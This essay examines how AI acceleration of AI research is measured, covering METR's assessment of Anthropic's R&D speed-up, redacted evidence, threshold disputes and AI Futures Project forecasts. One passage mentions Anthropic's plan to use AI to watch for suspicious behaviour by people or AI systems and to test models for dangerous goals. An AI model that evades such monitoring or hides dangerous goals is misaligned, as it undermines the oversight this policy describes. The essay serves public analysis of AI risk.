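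Expectations are worth counting because a benchmark score appears only after the research that produced the model, so a company that waits for the scores may be months late. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic has not published enough of them.

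### METR's assessment of the evidence

METR had more access than other outsiders. Its staff spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

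The main evidence is AECI, the capability index that Kaplan used in his reply to OpenAI. METR estimated that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The choice of tasks and models therefore affects this narrower threshold too, much as Majumdar's argument would predict.

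Choosing a baseline is another difficulty. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with both the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without significant help from AI and the progress it would expect without that help. METR's figure of 1.9 times is relative to one particular period. If progress in an earlier period without AI help had been 20% faster than in that one, current progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast.

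Establishing how much of the acceleration comes from AI is harder still. METR guessed perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times its old level. But researchers can't rerun the year without AI to check. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's explanation for an earlier jump in capability. After interviews with the people involved, Anthropic credited human research. It said this was its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate publicly.

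The public can't check much of METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern if the aim is to avoid a race, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgment.

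Outside review has still been valuable. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, although METR agreed with the conclusion for other reasons. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

The August risk report shows how a sharp threshold can hide uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while the private version called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that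 most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement, but it can change whether a model is judged to have crossed the threshold.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones instead of a single date for AGI. One milestone in its 2025 forecasting model is an automated coder that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Another is a superhuman AI researcher that could also replace the company's researchers, including in judging which experiments to run. The next major milestone after that is AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

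Superintelligence comes last, and the group defines it unusually specifically. The AI must be ahead of the best people by twice as much as they are ahead of a typical professional. In chess, if a typical professional had a rating of 2,500 and the champion 2,850, a superintelligent player would need 3,550. Most kinds of work have no such rating, so the definition is hard to apply.

These milestones separate things that "AGI" combines. A system could replace AI researchers and still be unable to run a shop, or it could help research a great deal without replacing any researcher. METR found something like the second case at Anthropic, where AI was speeding up the work but couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

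### How the definition moves the date

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The table compares the new forecasts with some earlier claims and forecasts.

| Source | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, September 2026 | AGI, in his personal view | Already here |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
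| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Adam Khoja, 2025 | A score of at least 95 on the Hendrycks scale | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2116 |

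Comparing the top row with the bottom one would exaggerate the effect of definitions, because the forecasters differ and AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2026. The two survey rows are a fairer comparison because they come from the same study. Definitions also affect how much forecasts change. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, while the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

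Better definitions wouldn't end the disagreements. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AI will arrive.

The new AI Futures forecasts rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, and calculates that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. This evidence is a serious reason to expect faster progress, but the forecasts can't be more certain than the estimate they rely on. If the true acceleration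 were 1.4 instead of 1.9, the extrapolation would be very different.

### Whether narrower thresholds do better

Anthropic's threshold is clearly better than AGI in one respect, because it concerns a specific effect that could be dangerous even if AI remained poor at most jobs. Anthropic's policy also pairs the threshold with plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and test models more thoroughly for dangerous goals.

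However, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry that the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that declaring AGI wouldn't tell anyone what to do also applies here, though less strongly.

Other problems remain, though they are smaller. "A substantial part" is as open to interpretation as "most economically valuable work", and Anthropic still decides for itself whether the threshold has been met. Its incentives are mixed, since rapid progress may attract investors while an admission of danger may attract regulators. Measurement is also getting harder, as Kinniment and colleagues found, just when it matters most. METR's estimate of acceleration already depends mostly on well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest.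 OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity is less vague, but it leaves out much of what makes models capable.

How precise a threshold must be depends on what happens when it is crossed. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their long-term assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Half of AI research is as hard to measure as most of the world's work, but a government that reconsidered its plans at 45% would lose little. A law that stopped companies from training new models once AI passed the halfway mark would need an agreed way to measure that share, and someone outside the companies with enough access to measure it.
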